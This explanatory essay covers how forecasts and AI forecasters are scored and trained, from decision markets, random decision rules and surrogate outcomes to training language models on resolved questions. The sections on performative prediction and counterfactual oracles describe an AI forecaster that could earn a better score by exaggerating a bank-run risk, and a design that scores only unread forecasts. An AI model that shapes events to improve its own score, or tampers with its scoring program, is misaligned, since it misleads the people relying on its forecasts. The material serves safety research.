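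Both sides agree that conditional prices can mislead but disagree about how often a careful organizer could prevent it. Hanson's precautions seem feasible for a board with a fixed meeting date. But a parliament that debates a mandate for months while hospital reports arrive is much closer to Dynomight's second coin market.

### Letting chance decide

Forecasters may also have a reason to lie. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) describes a company that will invest in either solar or wind energy, whichever has the better forecast. The current forecast gives solar a 67 percent chance of profit and wind a 40 percent chance. One last expert agrees about wind but knows that solar's chance is only 33 percent. The company pays experts for improving the forecast of the option it chooses.

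If the expert is honest, the company chooses wind, and the expert earns nothing because they have not improved the wind forecast. If the expert pretends that wind has no chance, the company invests in solar and pays the expert for correcting the solar forecast. Othman and Sandholm noticed this problem in 2010 and showed that no scoring rule can guarantee honesty about every option if the forecasts fully determine the choice.

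Chen and colleagues prove that the company must give every option some chance of being chosen, however small. It then divides the expert's score by the chosen option's probability, as the employment office did with its old records. On average the expert earns as much as if the company had tried both options and scored both forecasts, so lying about wind no longer earns the expert more. Chen and colleagues compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question per exam. Students won't work on questions they know will never be graded. According to *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021), forecasters don't need to know the probabilities in advance, as long as they trust that none is zero.

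Randomization also solves the problem with the mandate. Suppose governments let a coin toss decide whether to impose a mandate in 1 percent of epidemics, and only those epidemics count toward a forecaster's score. Among those epidemics, severe ones are equally common with and without a mandate. The best forecasts are then 315,000 with a mandate and 350,000 without one, and the difference is the true effect.

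Hanson suggests that a government could randomly reject about 5 percent of the policies it would otherwise adopt, which would do less harm than randomly adopting bad ones. The question put to forecasters has to mention this random rejection. If it still asked about deaths without a mandate, whatever the reason for not having one, the estimate would rise only from 230,000 to about 241,000. If it covered only the mandates rejected at random, the estimate would be 470,000. Comparing that with the estimate of 423,000 deaths with a mandate gives the correct average effect in the epidemics where governments wanted a mandate.

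The scores get noisier as the chance of a random decision shrinks. For example, a forecaster who always reports 50 percent has a Brier score of 0.25 whatever happens. If a decision counts with probability ε, the weighted score is 0.25/ε when it counts and 0 when it doesn't. The average is still 0.25, but the standard deviation is 0.25 × √((1 − ε)/ε).

| Chance that a decision counts | Weighted score when it does | Standard deviation | Decisions needed for a standard error of 0.05 |
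|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.5 | 0.75 | 225 |
| 1% | 25 | 2.5 | 2,475 |
| 0.1% | 250 | 7.9 | 24,975 |

In each row, only about 25 decisions count. An employment office makes that many random assignments in a week, but no country will hold 2,475 votes on vaccine mandates. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) adds that small probabilities expose the organizer to large worst-case losses, because the payout is enormous if a rare option is selected. *Implementing Securities Based Decision Markets with Stochastic Decision Rules* (Wang, 2020) proposes passing this risk to an insurer.

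If organizers kept the small probability but skipped the large payouts, manipulation would be cheap. The essay on futarchy imagines a contractor that bids up the market on its own proposal. If bets count only 1 percent of the time and officials usually follow the prices anyway, the contractor could profitably risk about 160 times the value of the contract. Chen and colleagues' rule would multiply gains and losses by 100, which restores the expected cost of a dishonest bid.

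### Asking for a recommendation

In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer study a decision maker who won't act at random but asks an expert to recommend an action, always follows the recommendation, and pays the expert according to the outcome. The Brier score would be a bad way to set the payment because it can reward the expert for recommending the worse action. Suppose one treatment cures half of all patients and another cures nobody. An expert who recommends the first and forecasts a 50% chance of a cure has an expected penalty of 0.25, but could avoid any penalty by recommending the second and predicting failure.

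Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that payments can reward an expert for honestly recommending an action and honestly estimating how good the result will be on average, but not for honestly predicting anything else about the outcome. For example, a reward for predicting how much the outcome might vary would tempt the expert to recommend the action with the most predictable outcome.

The payment schemes that work amount to selling the expert shares in the project at rising prices. Suppose the first share costs $1, the second $2 and so on, and each pays more the better the project turns out. An expert who expects $6 per share will stop buying once the price passes $6, which reveals the estimate. Owning shares also gives the expert a reason to recommend the best action. If there are several experts, none can be allowed to bet against the project, since they might then recommend a bad action.

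The ministry could use such a scheme to learn whether to impose a mandate and how many deaths to expect if it follows the advice. It would not learn how many lives the decision saved, because the expert has no incentive to be accurate about the rejected option. An AI system rewarded this way would also have a stake in what happens, which some safety researchers want to avoid by building systems that only make predictions.

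### Forecasts that change the outcome

Even a system that only makes predictions can affect the world if people read them. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper whose AI system forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. If the system reports a probability p, the actual probability becomes

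p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The table shows what this implies for five possible reports.

| Reported chance of a run | Actual chance after the report | Expected Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8% | 0.078 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 95% | 0.054 |

The reports of 10, 60 and 90 percent are honest in that each matches the probability that results from publishing it. Oesterheld and colleagues call them fixed points. The reports of 10 and 90 percent get the same score, though the bank probably survives after the first and probably fails after the second. The best score comes from announcing that a run is certain, which exaggerates the risk and makes a run very likely.

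The Brier score is guaranteed to reward honesty only if the forecaster can't affect the event. Here the forecast changes the event's actual probability q, so the forecaster can lower the q(1 − q) part of the expected score by making the event more predictable.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring report is almost never a fixed point, meaning a forecast that still matches the forecaster's beliefs once it has been made. In their simulations of a simple invented setting, errors of more than 5 to 10 percent were common. For yes-or-no questions where the forecast has limited influence, they can design scoring rules that bring the best-scoring report as close to a fixed point as they like, but they prove that this is impossible with more than two outcomes.

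If developers repeatedly retrain the system on the latest outcomes, as though its reports had not affected those outcomes, it ends up at or near a fixed point. In the bank example, it would settle at 10 percent if it started below 60 percent and at 90 percent if it started above. The forecasts would then be honest, but the bank's survival would depend on where training began.

### Scoring only the forecasts nobody reads

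Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose a way to remove the incentive to influence events. A random device determines what happens to each forecast:

1. Most of the time, the operators shut the system down with a reward of zero and only then read the forecast.
2. Occasionally, nobody ever reads it. An automatic program records the forecast, waits for the outcome, and rewards the system with a proper scoring rule.

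The system earns a reward only when nobody reads its forecast, so its best strategy is to predict what would happen if nobody read it. The newspaper's system would gain nothing by frightening depositors, because they never see the forecasts that can earn a reward. The reward is again tied to an outcome that the forecast can't influence, provided that the system can't tamper with the automatic program.

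Armstrong and O'Rourke tested this on a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 imaginary companies. When nobody read a forecast, the companies earned between 0 and 25. When people did read it, the profit was 70 percent of that amount plus 60 percent of the forecast. The network learned only from the unread forecasts. Its error on those fell to zero, but its forecasts remained wrong when people read them. For a company that would earn 6 if nobody read the forecast, it predicted 6, and the company earned 7.8 once people read that. If they had read a forecast of 10.5 instead, the company would have earned 10.5.

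People who ask about coming dangers usually want to know what will happen if nobody acts on the answer. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that a good warning should prove false because people heed it. The paper describes a design in which the cases where nobody reads the forecast occur only in the system's internal model of the world, so nobody has to hide a real warning. The forecasts then depend on how well the model represents those cases.

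When operators actually hide a system's forecast, they must also avoid putting the same question to a second system. Otherwise, the first system might predict how people would react to the second system's answer. As with random decisions, hiding fewer forecasts produces less feedback.

Hiding a forecast removes only the forecast's influence. Armstrong and O'Rourke note that asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if somebody tries the treatment when the answer stays hidden. To learn a mandate's effect this way, the ministry would have to hide the forecast and choose the policy at random on the same occasion. If it did both 1 percent of the time, a country facing a single epidemic would have a 1 percent chance of scoring a forecast.

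## Using early outcomes in place of distant ones

Randomizing a policy doesn't remove the wait if the outcome that matters is years away. An employment office that assigns job coaches by coin toss will know within a year how many more people found work, but must wait ten years to learn how many more are still working. Until then, nobody can score an AI system's prediction of the ten-year effect, but the office can use the early results to estimate the later ones and compare the prediction with that estimate.

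A surrogate outcome is an early measurement used in place of a distant outcome. Cancer trials, for example, often measure whether tumors shrink, because measuring how long patients live would take too long.

### The surrogate index

Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several early measurements into one prediction of the late outcome. They need two sets of data. One is a recent experiment with only early outcomes. The other is a set of older records with both early and late outcomes, which need not include who got the treatment. The employment office would proceed as follows:

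1. Sort the people in the old records by their situation after one year, and compute the share of each group who had a job ten years on. This share is the surrogate index. With many early measurements, a statistical model replaces the groups.
2. Give each person in the new experiment the index for their situation after one year.
3. Subtract the average index of the people without a coach from the average index of those with one.

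Here is an invented example:

| Situation after one year | Employed ten years on (old records) | Share of coached people | Share of uncoached people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job and new qualification | 80% | 20% | 10% |
| Job only | 60% | 40% | 40% |
| New qualification only | 50% | 10% | 10% |
| Neither | 30% | 30% | 40% |

The average index is 54 percent with a coach and 49 percent without one, so the estimated ten-year effect is 5 percentage points, compared with a 10-point effect on employment after one year. The ten-year estimate is smaller because, in the old records, many people who had a job early on later lost it, and many who didn't have one later found work.

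The estimate is right under three assumptions. One is that nothing confounds the treatment in the experiment, which the coin toss ensures. Another is comparability, which means that people with the same early outcomes have the same prospects in the old records as in the experiment. The last is surrogacy, a condition that Ross Prentice proposed in 1989. Once we know a person's early outcomes, learning whether they had the treatment must tell us nothing more about the late one:

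P(Y | S, T) = P(Y | S),

where Y is the late outcome, S the early outcomes and T the treatment. Researchers usually also take account of characteristics recorded before the treatment, such as age.

Surrogacy fails if the treatment affects the late outcome in ways the early measurements miss. Suppose the coaches urge people to take the first job on offer, and these jobs tend not to last. Coached people who have a job after one year might then be 10 points less likely to be working at ten years than the old records suggest. Since 60 percent of coached people have a job after one year, the true ten-year employment rate for all coached people would be 48 percent instead of 54. The index would show a benefit even though coaching did slight harm.

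*Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) points out that surrogacy can also fail when a hidden cause affects both the early and the late outcomes, even if the early outcomes capture everything the treatment does. Healthy people, for instance, may find work sooner and keep it longer. Coaching helps some people in poor health find jobs they would not have found alone, so an early job is a weaker sign of good health among coached people than among the rest. The index treats an early job the same way in both groups, so it overestimates the effect of coaching. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) develops a version of the method for data with hidden causes.

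The office can't detect either problem, because it never knows both the treatment and the ten-year outcome for the same person. Athey and colleagues prove that data of this kind can never refute the assumptions.

Comparability also becomes less plausible as the horizon grows. To estimate an effect forty years ahead, the office would need records of people who were looking for work forty years ago and would have to assume that an early job leads to the same kind of career now as it did then.

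### The CAST heart trial

Many people have extra, irregular heartbeats after a heart attack. Fleming and DeMets (1996) report in *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* that people with these irregular rhythms have almost four times the risk of death from cardiac complications. Three drugs (encainide, flecainide and moricizine) suppressed the rhythms, and the US Food and Drug Administration approved them for patients with life-threatening or severe symptoms, although nobody had tested whether they prolonged life. More than 200,000 Americans a year eventually took them.

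The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) then recruited heart attack patients whose extra beats the drugs could suppress, and randomly gave them a drug or a placebo. The researchers stopped the encainide and flecainide parts early, after following patients for an average of ten months. In the final count, 63 of the 755 patients on those two drugs had died (8.3 percent), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5 percent).

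The surrogacy assumption failed. Random assignment ruled out confounding of the treatment, and comparability may well have held, since untreated patients with fewer extra beats may have lived longer. But patients on the drugs had fewer extra beats and died more often, so the drugs must have affected survival in some way that the count of beats did not reflect. If extra beats had been only a sign of a damaged heart, that would explain why suppressing them did no good, but not why more patients died. An index based on untreated patients would have predicted that the drugs saved lives.

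A surrogate that works for one treatment can fail for another. Fleming and DeMets describe an analysis of 50 trials of treatments that lowered cholesterol by an average of 10 percent. Deaths from coronary heart disease fell by 9 percent, but deaths from other causes rose by 24 percent, and total deaths rose by 1 percent. In a later trial, a newer drug, simvastatin, lowered cholesterol by 25 percent and total deaths by 30 percent. The evidence for a surrogate always comes from earlier treatments, so it may not hold for a new one.

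### Tests against long-run experiments

Athey and colleagues tested their index on GAIN, a job program for welfare recipients in California. In a randomized trial of 5,445 people in Riverside, the program raised employment by an average of 6.4 percentage points over nine years. The researchers set aside the later Riverside results and tried to estimate this effect from the early results. The old records came from 13,725 people in three other places, and the researchers ignored which of them had taken part in the program.

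| Early results used | Average effect so far (points) | Surrogate index estimate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 quarter | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 quarters | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 quarters | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 quarters | 10.8 | 6.5 |

After six quarters, anyone who assumed that the effect would last would have overestimated it by more than 80 percent, while the index gave an almost exactly correct estimate.

The test was somewhat easy because the nine-year average includes those six quarters, which make up a sixth of it. Comparability also failed when the researchers checked it against the late outcomes. Among people with the same early results, the employment rate was about 1 percentage point lower in Riverside than elsewhere. This gap cancels out if it is the same with and without the program, which may be why the estimate was still close. Without assuming comparability, the same data are consistent with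 any effect from −7.6 to +19.4 points.

In *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data*, Bernard, Lee and Wang (2023) used an index of early outcomes to estimate effects 5 to 20 years after treatment in nine randomized trials of development programs, such as cash transfers in Colombia and deworming in Kenya. The true effects averaged 0.105 standard deviations, and the estimates were too low by 0.05 to 0.07, depending on the version of the index. They built the index from each trial's own untreated participants, so differences between populations are unlikely to explain the error. The most likely explanation is that the programs also worked through channels the early surveys missed.

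Their suggestion to treat the index as a reasonable lower bound on the long-run effect seems too generous as a general rule. The errors varied enough that, if they followed a bell curve, more than a quarter of the estimates would be too high, and in CAST the surrogate pointed in the wrong direction. The estimates also look more certain than they are. Their standard errors don't include the bias, and were about half those of the real long-run results because the index leaves out much of the random variation in people's lives.

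Online companies can test surrogates far more often, though over much shorter periods. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) compares Netflix decisions based on an index after two weeks with decisions based on actual results after two months. Of the changes that the index favored, 79 percent also passed on the two-month results. The index favored 65 percent of all the changes that passed on those results. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), an index accurately predicted effects on revenue over 18 months after only the first month.

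*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the views of 26 experts, most of them from online platforms. The experts thought effects seldom change sign over time, but they knew of exceptions. When YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower, people watched 0.5 percent less after three weeks and more after three months. An early outcome can also stop predicting the later one once people try to raise it. If users who return after seven days tend to stay for sixty, a team might send everyone a notification every seven days. More people would return on the seventh day, but they would not necessarily be more likely to stay.

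An AI developer could reward a model for predicting the index instead of waiting for the late outcome. Real early results would determine the reward, but the model would also learn the index's errors. In the nine development trials, it would have learned to predict long-run effects at little more than half their true size.

### Records of long-range forecasts

The planning office can't use this method for its question about an event in the 2060s, because there is no large set of similar cases with known outcomes. The office has to rely on somebody's judgment, so it would help to know how accurate such judgments have been in the past.

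There are few records of long-range forecasts to consult. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), Luke Muehlhauser of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy looked for forecasts that reached at least ten years ahead and found most of them hard to score. Many were too vague, and the facts needed to check others were hard to find. Few came with probabilities or a simple baseline for comparison. Suppose someone predicted in 1970 that computers would transform office work by 2000. They were right in a sense, but it is hard to say how much credit they deserve without a definition of "transform", a probability, or any idea of what other people expected at the time.

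In 1988 and 1997, Philip Tetlock, whose research identified the first superforecasters, asked experts for the probabilities of political events over the next 5, 10 and 25 years. The questions were about things that change slowly, to give the forecasters a fair chance. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored the answers in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2023). Specialists did better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. Accuracy also fell faster as forecasts looked further ahead on the topics where specialists had no advantage in the short run.

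That is some evidence that short-run skill carries over, but it comes from very few independent events. Only Pakistan and North Korea carried out a first nuclear test in the period the forecasts covered. There were more border changes, but many followed from the collapse of the Soviet Union, so a forecaster who foresaw that one event could have been right about a dozen new borders.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 looked much further ahead. The participants, roughly half of them superforecasters and half experts, exchanged arguments and gave probabilities for events as late as 2100. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, the Forecasting Research Institute's research director gives the main results:

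| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | 6% | 1% |
| At least 10% of humanity dies within five years | 20% | 9% |

The institute found no significant difference in accuracy between the two groups on the near-term questions it has scored. Both underestimated progress in AI. Superforecasters gave a 2.3 percent chance, and experts an 8.6 percent chance, that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which happened that July. Accuracy on these questions was also unrelated to how much long-term risk people saw, so the scores gave no reason to prefer either group's view of extinction risk.

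Even waiting until 2100 would provide little evidence about which group was right. The superforecasters gave humanity a 99 percent chance of surviving until then and the experts gave it 94 percent, so survival would favor the superforecasters by 0.99/0.94, or about 1.05 to 1. Someone who started out trusting both groups equally would end up 51 percent confident in the superforecasters. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 would take 58 independent periods of this length, all without an extinction.

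### From short-run skill to long-run skill

Anyone who trusts a forecaster's predictions about the 2060s because of a good record of predicting elections a year ahead is using that record as a surrogate. To build an index for it, they would need many forecasters with scores on both kinds of question, and hardly any exist. So they have to assume that the same abilities matter at both horizons. Some probably do, such as knowing how often similar things have happened. Others, such as reacting quickly to news, are of little use for a forecast that people need now and can't revise later. They also have to assume that the patterns a forecaster has learned will still hold in forty years.

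The questions also have to stay similar in kind, and usually they don't. The tournaments that made superforecasters famous used events with a likelihood of 10 to 90 percent, according to *False Dichotomy Alert*, a reply by Tetlock, Lu and Mellers to Nassim Taleb and other critics who had called the research a "masquerade". The objection, as the paper describes it, is that slightly better forecasts of next year's temperature are worth nothing if the forecasters miss a one in 10,000 chance of a sudden rise of 3 degrees. Such a mistake would hardly affect the usual scores. Under the Brier score, someone who put that chance at zero would expect to lose a hundred-millionth of a point.

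Tetlock and colleagues concede much of this. They expect the benefit of superforecasting methods to shrink toward zero as events become rarer, and they say nobody has tested how quickly. They argue that people can't guard against every disaster, so they have to judge which are likely enough to matter, and that better short-run forecasts can give early warning. Using rough estimates of skill, they calculate that an ordinary forecaster who catches 84 percent of real threats would raise a false alarm in 67 percent of cases with no real threat, compared with 50 percent for a superforecaster who catches the same share. But those skill estimates also come from the 10 to 90 percent range.

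In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argue that better forecasting would save a great many lives even if forecasts improved only for events one to five years away. For longer horizons, they propose scoring forecasters on how well they predict one another's judgments.

Short-run events may also reveal little about long-run ones. Karger describes a separate study of 22 people who disagreed about the risk from AI by 2100. The worried group put it at 25 percent and the skeptics at 0.1 percent. After each person had spent 50 to 100 hours on the study, their estimates had hardly changed. They also looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and might narrow the gap, but they expected the best one to close only about 1 of the 25 percentage points.

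Much of their disagreement was about timing. Both groups thought it about 90 percent likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. The worried group put the chance of an AI disaster, broadly defined, within the next thousand years at 40 percent, and the skeptics put it at 30 percent. Both groups would have been alarmed if an independent evaluator had found that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The skeptics gave that a 1 percent chance of happening by 2030, and said it would raise their estimate of the risk by 2100 from 0.1 percent to 1 percent.

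## Training forecasters on questions that have resolved

An AI developer who wants good forecasts about the 2060s can train a model on thousands of recent questions with known answers, such as questions about tariffs and elections, then rely on it for questions without known answers. This strategy assumes that the training also improves forecasts that nobody will be able to check.

Suitable questions are plentiful because a developer can ask a language model to forecast events that happened after its training ended. The model's training data doesn't include the outcomes, but the developer already knows them and can score a forecast immediately instead of waiting months.

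### From a news story to a reward

One question in Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, was whether the Trump administration would announce an end to its 50 percent tariffs on Indian imports, or a suspension of them, before March 1, 2026. Training on such a question goes as follows:

1. A program uses news reports to write a question with a deadline and exact rules for deciding the answer.
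2. The developers choose a cutoff date, here January 15, and show the model only articles published by then. This is called temporal masking.
3. The model works through the question eight times and reports a probability each time.
4. A separate system, the resolver, reads articles published after the cutoff and records whether the event happened. It never sees the forecasts.
5. A proper scoring rule turns each probability into a reward.
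6. The training algorithm compares each reward with the group's average and adjusts the model, as in *AlphaBet*.

The standard version of GRPO, a popular algorithm, also divides each reward's difference from the group average by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. This undermines the scoring rule's incentive to forecast accurately. Suppose an event has a 20 percent chance of happening, and half of the model's forecasts are 10 percent and half are 30 percent. Under the Brier rule, the lower forecast scores better by 0.08 if the event doesn't happen, and the higher forecast scores better by 0.32 if it does. The event is four times as likely not to happen, so without the division these advantages balance on average and the model stays near 20 percent. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the two advantages equal in size. Because the lower forecast scores better four times out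 of five, the model's forecasts then drift toward zero.

Ye and colleagues prove a more general result. In their experiments, the division made the model's probabilities worse but hardly changed how often its top choice was right, so a developer who checked only accuracy would miss the problem.

Automatically written questions need a lot of filtering. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) had a language model write three questions about each of 248,000 news articles. A second model rejected 60 percent of them, usually because the article did not clearly settle the answer, and kept at most one question per article. More than 40 percent of the questions it selected contained the answer in their text, so it rewrote or discarded those. About 52,000 questions remained.

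Resolvers also make mistakes. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) compared an automatic resolver with a human expert on 100 questions and found four errors. The resolver swapped yes and no on two questions and answered two others that should have been cancelled. Swaps matter most for rare events. If a resolver swaps 2 percent of answers, an event with a 1 percent chance will seem to happen about 3 percent of the time, and a model rewarded on those answers will learn to predict about 3 percent.

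### What training has achieved

Chandak and colleagues used open-ended questions, such as who would become Ukraine's next prime minister. The model gives its best guess and a probability q that the guess is right. Its score is 1 − (1 − q)² if the guess is right and −q² if the guess is wrong.

This rule rewards honest probabilities but barely rewards guessing on hard questions. If the model's best guess has a 10 percent chance of being right, an honest forecast earns 0.01 on average, while declining to guess earns 0. A model trained on this score alone answered "Unknown", with almost no confidence, about 40 percent of the time. Adding one point for each correct answer reduced that to 4 percent and improved accuracy without making the probabilities worse. Rewarding correct answers alone made the model badly overconfident.

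An 8-billion-parameter model trained with the combined reward scored better on 302 new questions than GPT-OSS-120B, an open model about fifteen times its size.

Turtel and colleagues instead started with GPT-OSS-120B and compared five proper scoring rules on yes-or-no questions, training on 7,076 and testing on 965 others. Calibration error in the table is the average gap between forecast probabilities and how often the events happened. Lower is better in both columns.

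| Reward used in training | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.186 | 0.110 |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.057 |
| Logarithmic | 0.165 | 0.043 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.054 |
| Beta(2,8), which stresses low probabilities | 0.168 | 0.045 |
| Beta(8,8), which stresses probabilities near 50% | 0.173 | 0.095 |

About 28.5 percent of the test events happened, so someone who always predicted 28.5 percent would have had a Brier score of 0.204. The original model beat that score by 0.018 and the Brier-trained model beat it by 0.039, so training more than doubled the model's advantage over the constant forecast.

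All five rules give honest forecasts the best expected score, but they differ in how strongly they correct particular mistakes. If an event happens, a forecast of 10 percent scores better than a forecast of 1 percent by 0.17 under the Brier rule and by 2.3 under the logarithmic rule, which uses the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. With limited data and only 200 training steps, such differences can affect what the model learns. The small gaps between the best rules may be due to chance, though, because the main comparison used one training run for each.

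In *Forecast-Dojo*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026) built an environment that replays 1,568 events from the betting site Polymarket alongside 18.8 million dated news articles. A model can research and forecast the same event at several past dates. Most questions have more than two possible answers, and the score adds up the squared errors on every answer, so these scores are on a different scale from those in the table. Dividing the probability equally among the answers scores 0.771. The best of 12 models, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 0.546, and Polymarket's prices on the same dates scored 0.498.

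They also trained a smaller model to imitate a larger one's research. Its score improved from 0.924 to 0.749 (lower is better). This was a big gain, but the new score was still hardly better than that from dividing the probability equally. *AlphaBet* trained a different model in the same environment, with rewards based on outcomes, and improved its score from 0.731 to 0.626.

### How they compare with experts

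The most reliable comparisons between AI and human forecasters come from live tournaments, where forecasts are due before anyone knows the answers. In May 2026, AI systems on ForecastBench matched superforecasters on questions about data series such as economic statistics. In July, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, a system from Cassi AI became the first to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on prediction-market questions.

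The superforecasters in this comparison made their predictions in 2024, on different questions, and the institute uses a statistical adjustment to account for this. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* argues that claims of parity are therefore premature. Good Judgment has an interest in the result because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the institute agrees that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time. Early leads can also fade. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) notes that four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard in March, but only one still did in April, after more questions had resolved.

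The Metaculus tournament avoids the problem of old human forecasts because its professionals answer the same questions as the bots. The two teams were nearly tied in summer 2026, but Wilson notes that four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot.

Some of the AI systems' skill may come from other people's forecasts. ForecastBench supplies the current market price with each market question, and *The Copier Line* (Dominus, a pseudonym, 2026) found that no forecaster, human or AI, had reliably beaten that price. Nobody trades on whether a particular patient would have recovered without a drug, so a model answering that question has no price to start from.

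### When the answer leaks

Developers can't wait for live tournaments every time they change a model, so they mostly use backtests, which ask about past events as if they were still in the future. Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, describe how the answer can leak through the material the model reads or through its earlier training. *AI forecasting in 2026 what 11 analyses say* gives leakage as one reason to distrust published claims that AI beats superforecasters when those claims depend on backtests.

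Limiting a search engine to results from before the cutoff does not solve the first problem. A newspaper may update an old article with later news, and the order of the search results can reflect what happened afterwards. In *OracleProto*, Ma, Ruan and colleagues (2026) gave four models the same 300 questions under different search conditions. GLM-5 scored 45 out of 100 without search, 72 with a date-limited search, and 56 when another model also removed results that seemed to contain later information.

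The extra filter lowered the four models' scores by 13 to 16 points. In the main benchmark, only 11 points separated the best of 27 model configurations from the worst, so a backtest that doesn't filter carefully could easily rank them in the wrong order. The filter also removed legitimate material, such as schedules of coming events, so leaks don't account for the whole drop. In a check of 10,000 filtered results, 137 still contained facts from after the cutoff.

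Masking can't remove what a model has already learned. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested models with multiple-choice questions about past American economic figures, stock prices and interest-rate decisions. GPT-5 answered 76 percent correctly, compared with about 27 percent for guessing, but claimed to know only 38 percent of the answers. It was right on 61 percent of the questions where it reported not knowing the answer. When the researchers told it to answer as if it were an earlier date, it almost stopped claiming to know the outcomes, but its accuracy did not fall.

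The safest approach is to use events from after the model's release. Chandak and colleagues tested their model on such events but trained it on earlier ones, some of which its original training data may have covered.

Leaks do even more damage in training. The reward still depends on what actually happened, but the model can earn it by finding the answer instead of forecasting. When Chandak and colleagues trained a model on 30,000 unfiltered questions, many of which gave away the answer, it became worse at forecasting.

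Choosing questions because they have resolved can cause a different error. Suppose a developer collects 100 questions in 2025 about whether various leaders will leave office before 2030. By the end of 2026, 20 leaders have left, so 20 questions have resolved, all as yes. The other 80 can't resolve as no until 2030. A model trained on the resolved questions would learn to always predict yes. Developers can avoid this by using only questions whose original deadline has passed, but that excludes most long-range questions.

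### One outcome for each probability

Even with no leaks and a perfect resolver, a single outcome is noisy evidence of whether a probability was right. If an event has a 20 percent chance, a forecast of 20 percent gets a Brier penalty of 0.04 when the event doesn't happen and 0.64 when it does. When it does happen, training favors whichever attempts gave a higher probability, even if their reasoning was poor. More attempts at the same question don't reduce this noise, because they all share the same outcome.

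The number of questions needed to average out luck depends on the size of the mistake. If the true chance is always 70 percent, someone who says 70 will beat someone who says 60 by an average of 0.01 per question. It takes about 340 independent questions for that difference to reach two standard errors.

Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, tested how much such luck affects training. Levy rewarded one model for correctly solving school arithmetic problems with answers between 25 and 75. For another model, Levy treated each answer as a probability and replaced it with a random outcome, so an answer of 40 became 100 with a 40 percent chance and 0 otherwise. The second model's results were closer to the first model's in one run, but in another run with different random draws, they were closer to those of a model rewarded only for correct formatting.

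Levy therefore rewarded models for matching the current prices of 512 large Polymarket markets instead of waiting for outcomes. After training, a model with 1.5 billion parameters made predictions closer to the market prices than those of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model. But this shows only that it learned to imitate the market, whose prices could be wrong. Later results from Turtel and Chandak suggest that outcomes work as rewards when there are thousands of questions. Chandak and colleagues also argue that open-ended questions reduce the noise, because a model with bad reasoning will often guess a yes-or-no answer correctly but will rarely guess the right name.

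### From resolved questions to the rest

These studies provide little evidence about long horizons. Turtel and colleagues' questions covered 7 to 90 days, and every test event in *Forecast-Dojo* opened and closed within three months.

Even over such short periods, models did worse when the outcome was further away. With access to news, the 12 models in *Forecast-Dojo* had an average score of 0.670 in the first third of an event's life and 0.606 in the last third (lower is better). Market prices improved much more, from 0.597 to 0.438, so the models were closest to the market early on, when there was less news to follow. This is mildly encouraging for long-range questions, but the early gap may be small because scores tend to be similar when nobody knows much.

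Chandak and colleagues found that accuracy fell gradually from May to August 2025, both for their trained model and for others. The cause was probably the increasing age of the models' own knowledge rather than longer horizons, because the models could read articles until a month before each question resolved. A forecast for the 2060s has both problems, because the horizon is long and the model's knowledge will be decades out of date when the event arrives.

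Some evidence suggests that calibration carries over to other subjects. After training on news, Chandak and colleagues' model gave better-calibrated probabilities for its answers to general-knowledge and science questions. Its predictions for dates up to 2028 also became somewhat more consistent, although consistent predictions can all be wrong.

Accuracy depends on the subject. AI systems caught up with superforecasters on questions about data series before they caught up on prediction-market questions, which more often require judgment about unusual events. In Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, superforecasters worry that many of the benchmark's questions are about weather, sports and finance, where AI benefits from easy access to data.

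Developers also train on an unrepresentative selection of questions. Chandak and colleagues' dataset excluded numerical answers, and 45 percent of its answers were people's names and 20 percent were places. *Forecast-Dojo* kept only events with active trading and enough news coverage, and dropped those whose outcome traders already considered nearly certain. Such filters make the scores more reliable, but they remove many questions about rare disasters, obscure subjects and slow changes. The ministry's question about deaths without a mandate would fail even the first filter, because no news article could settle it.

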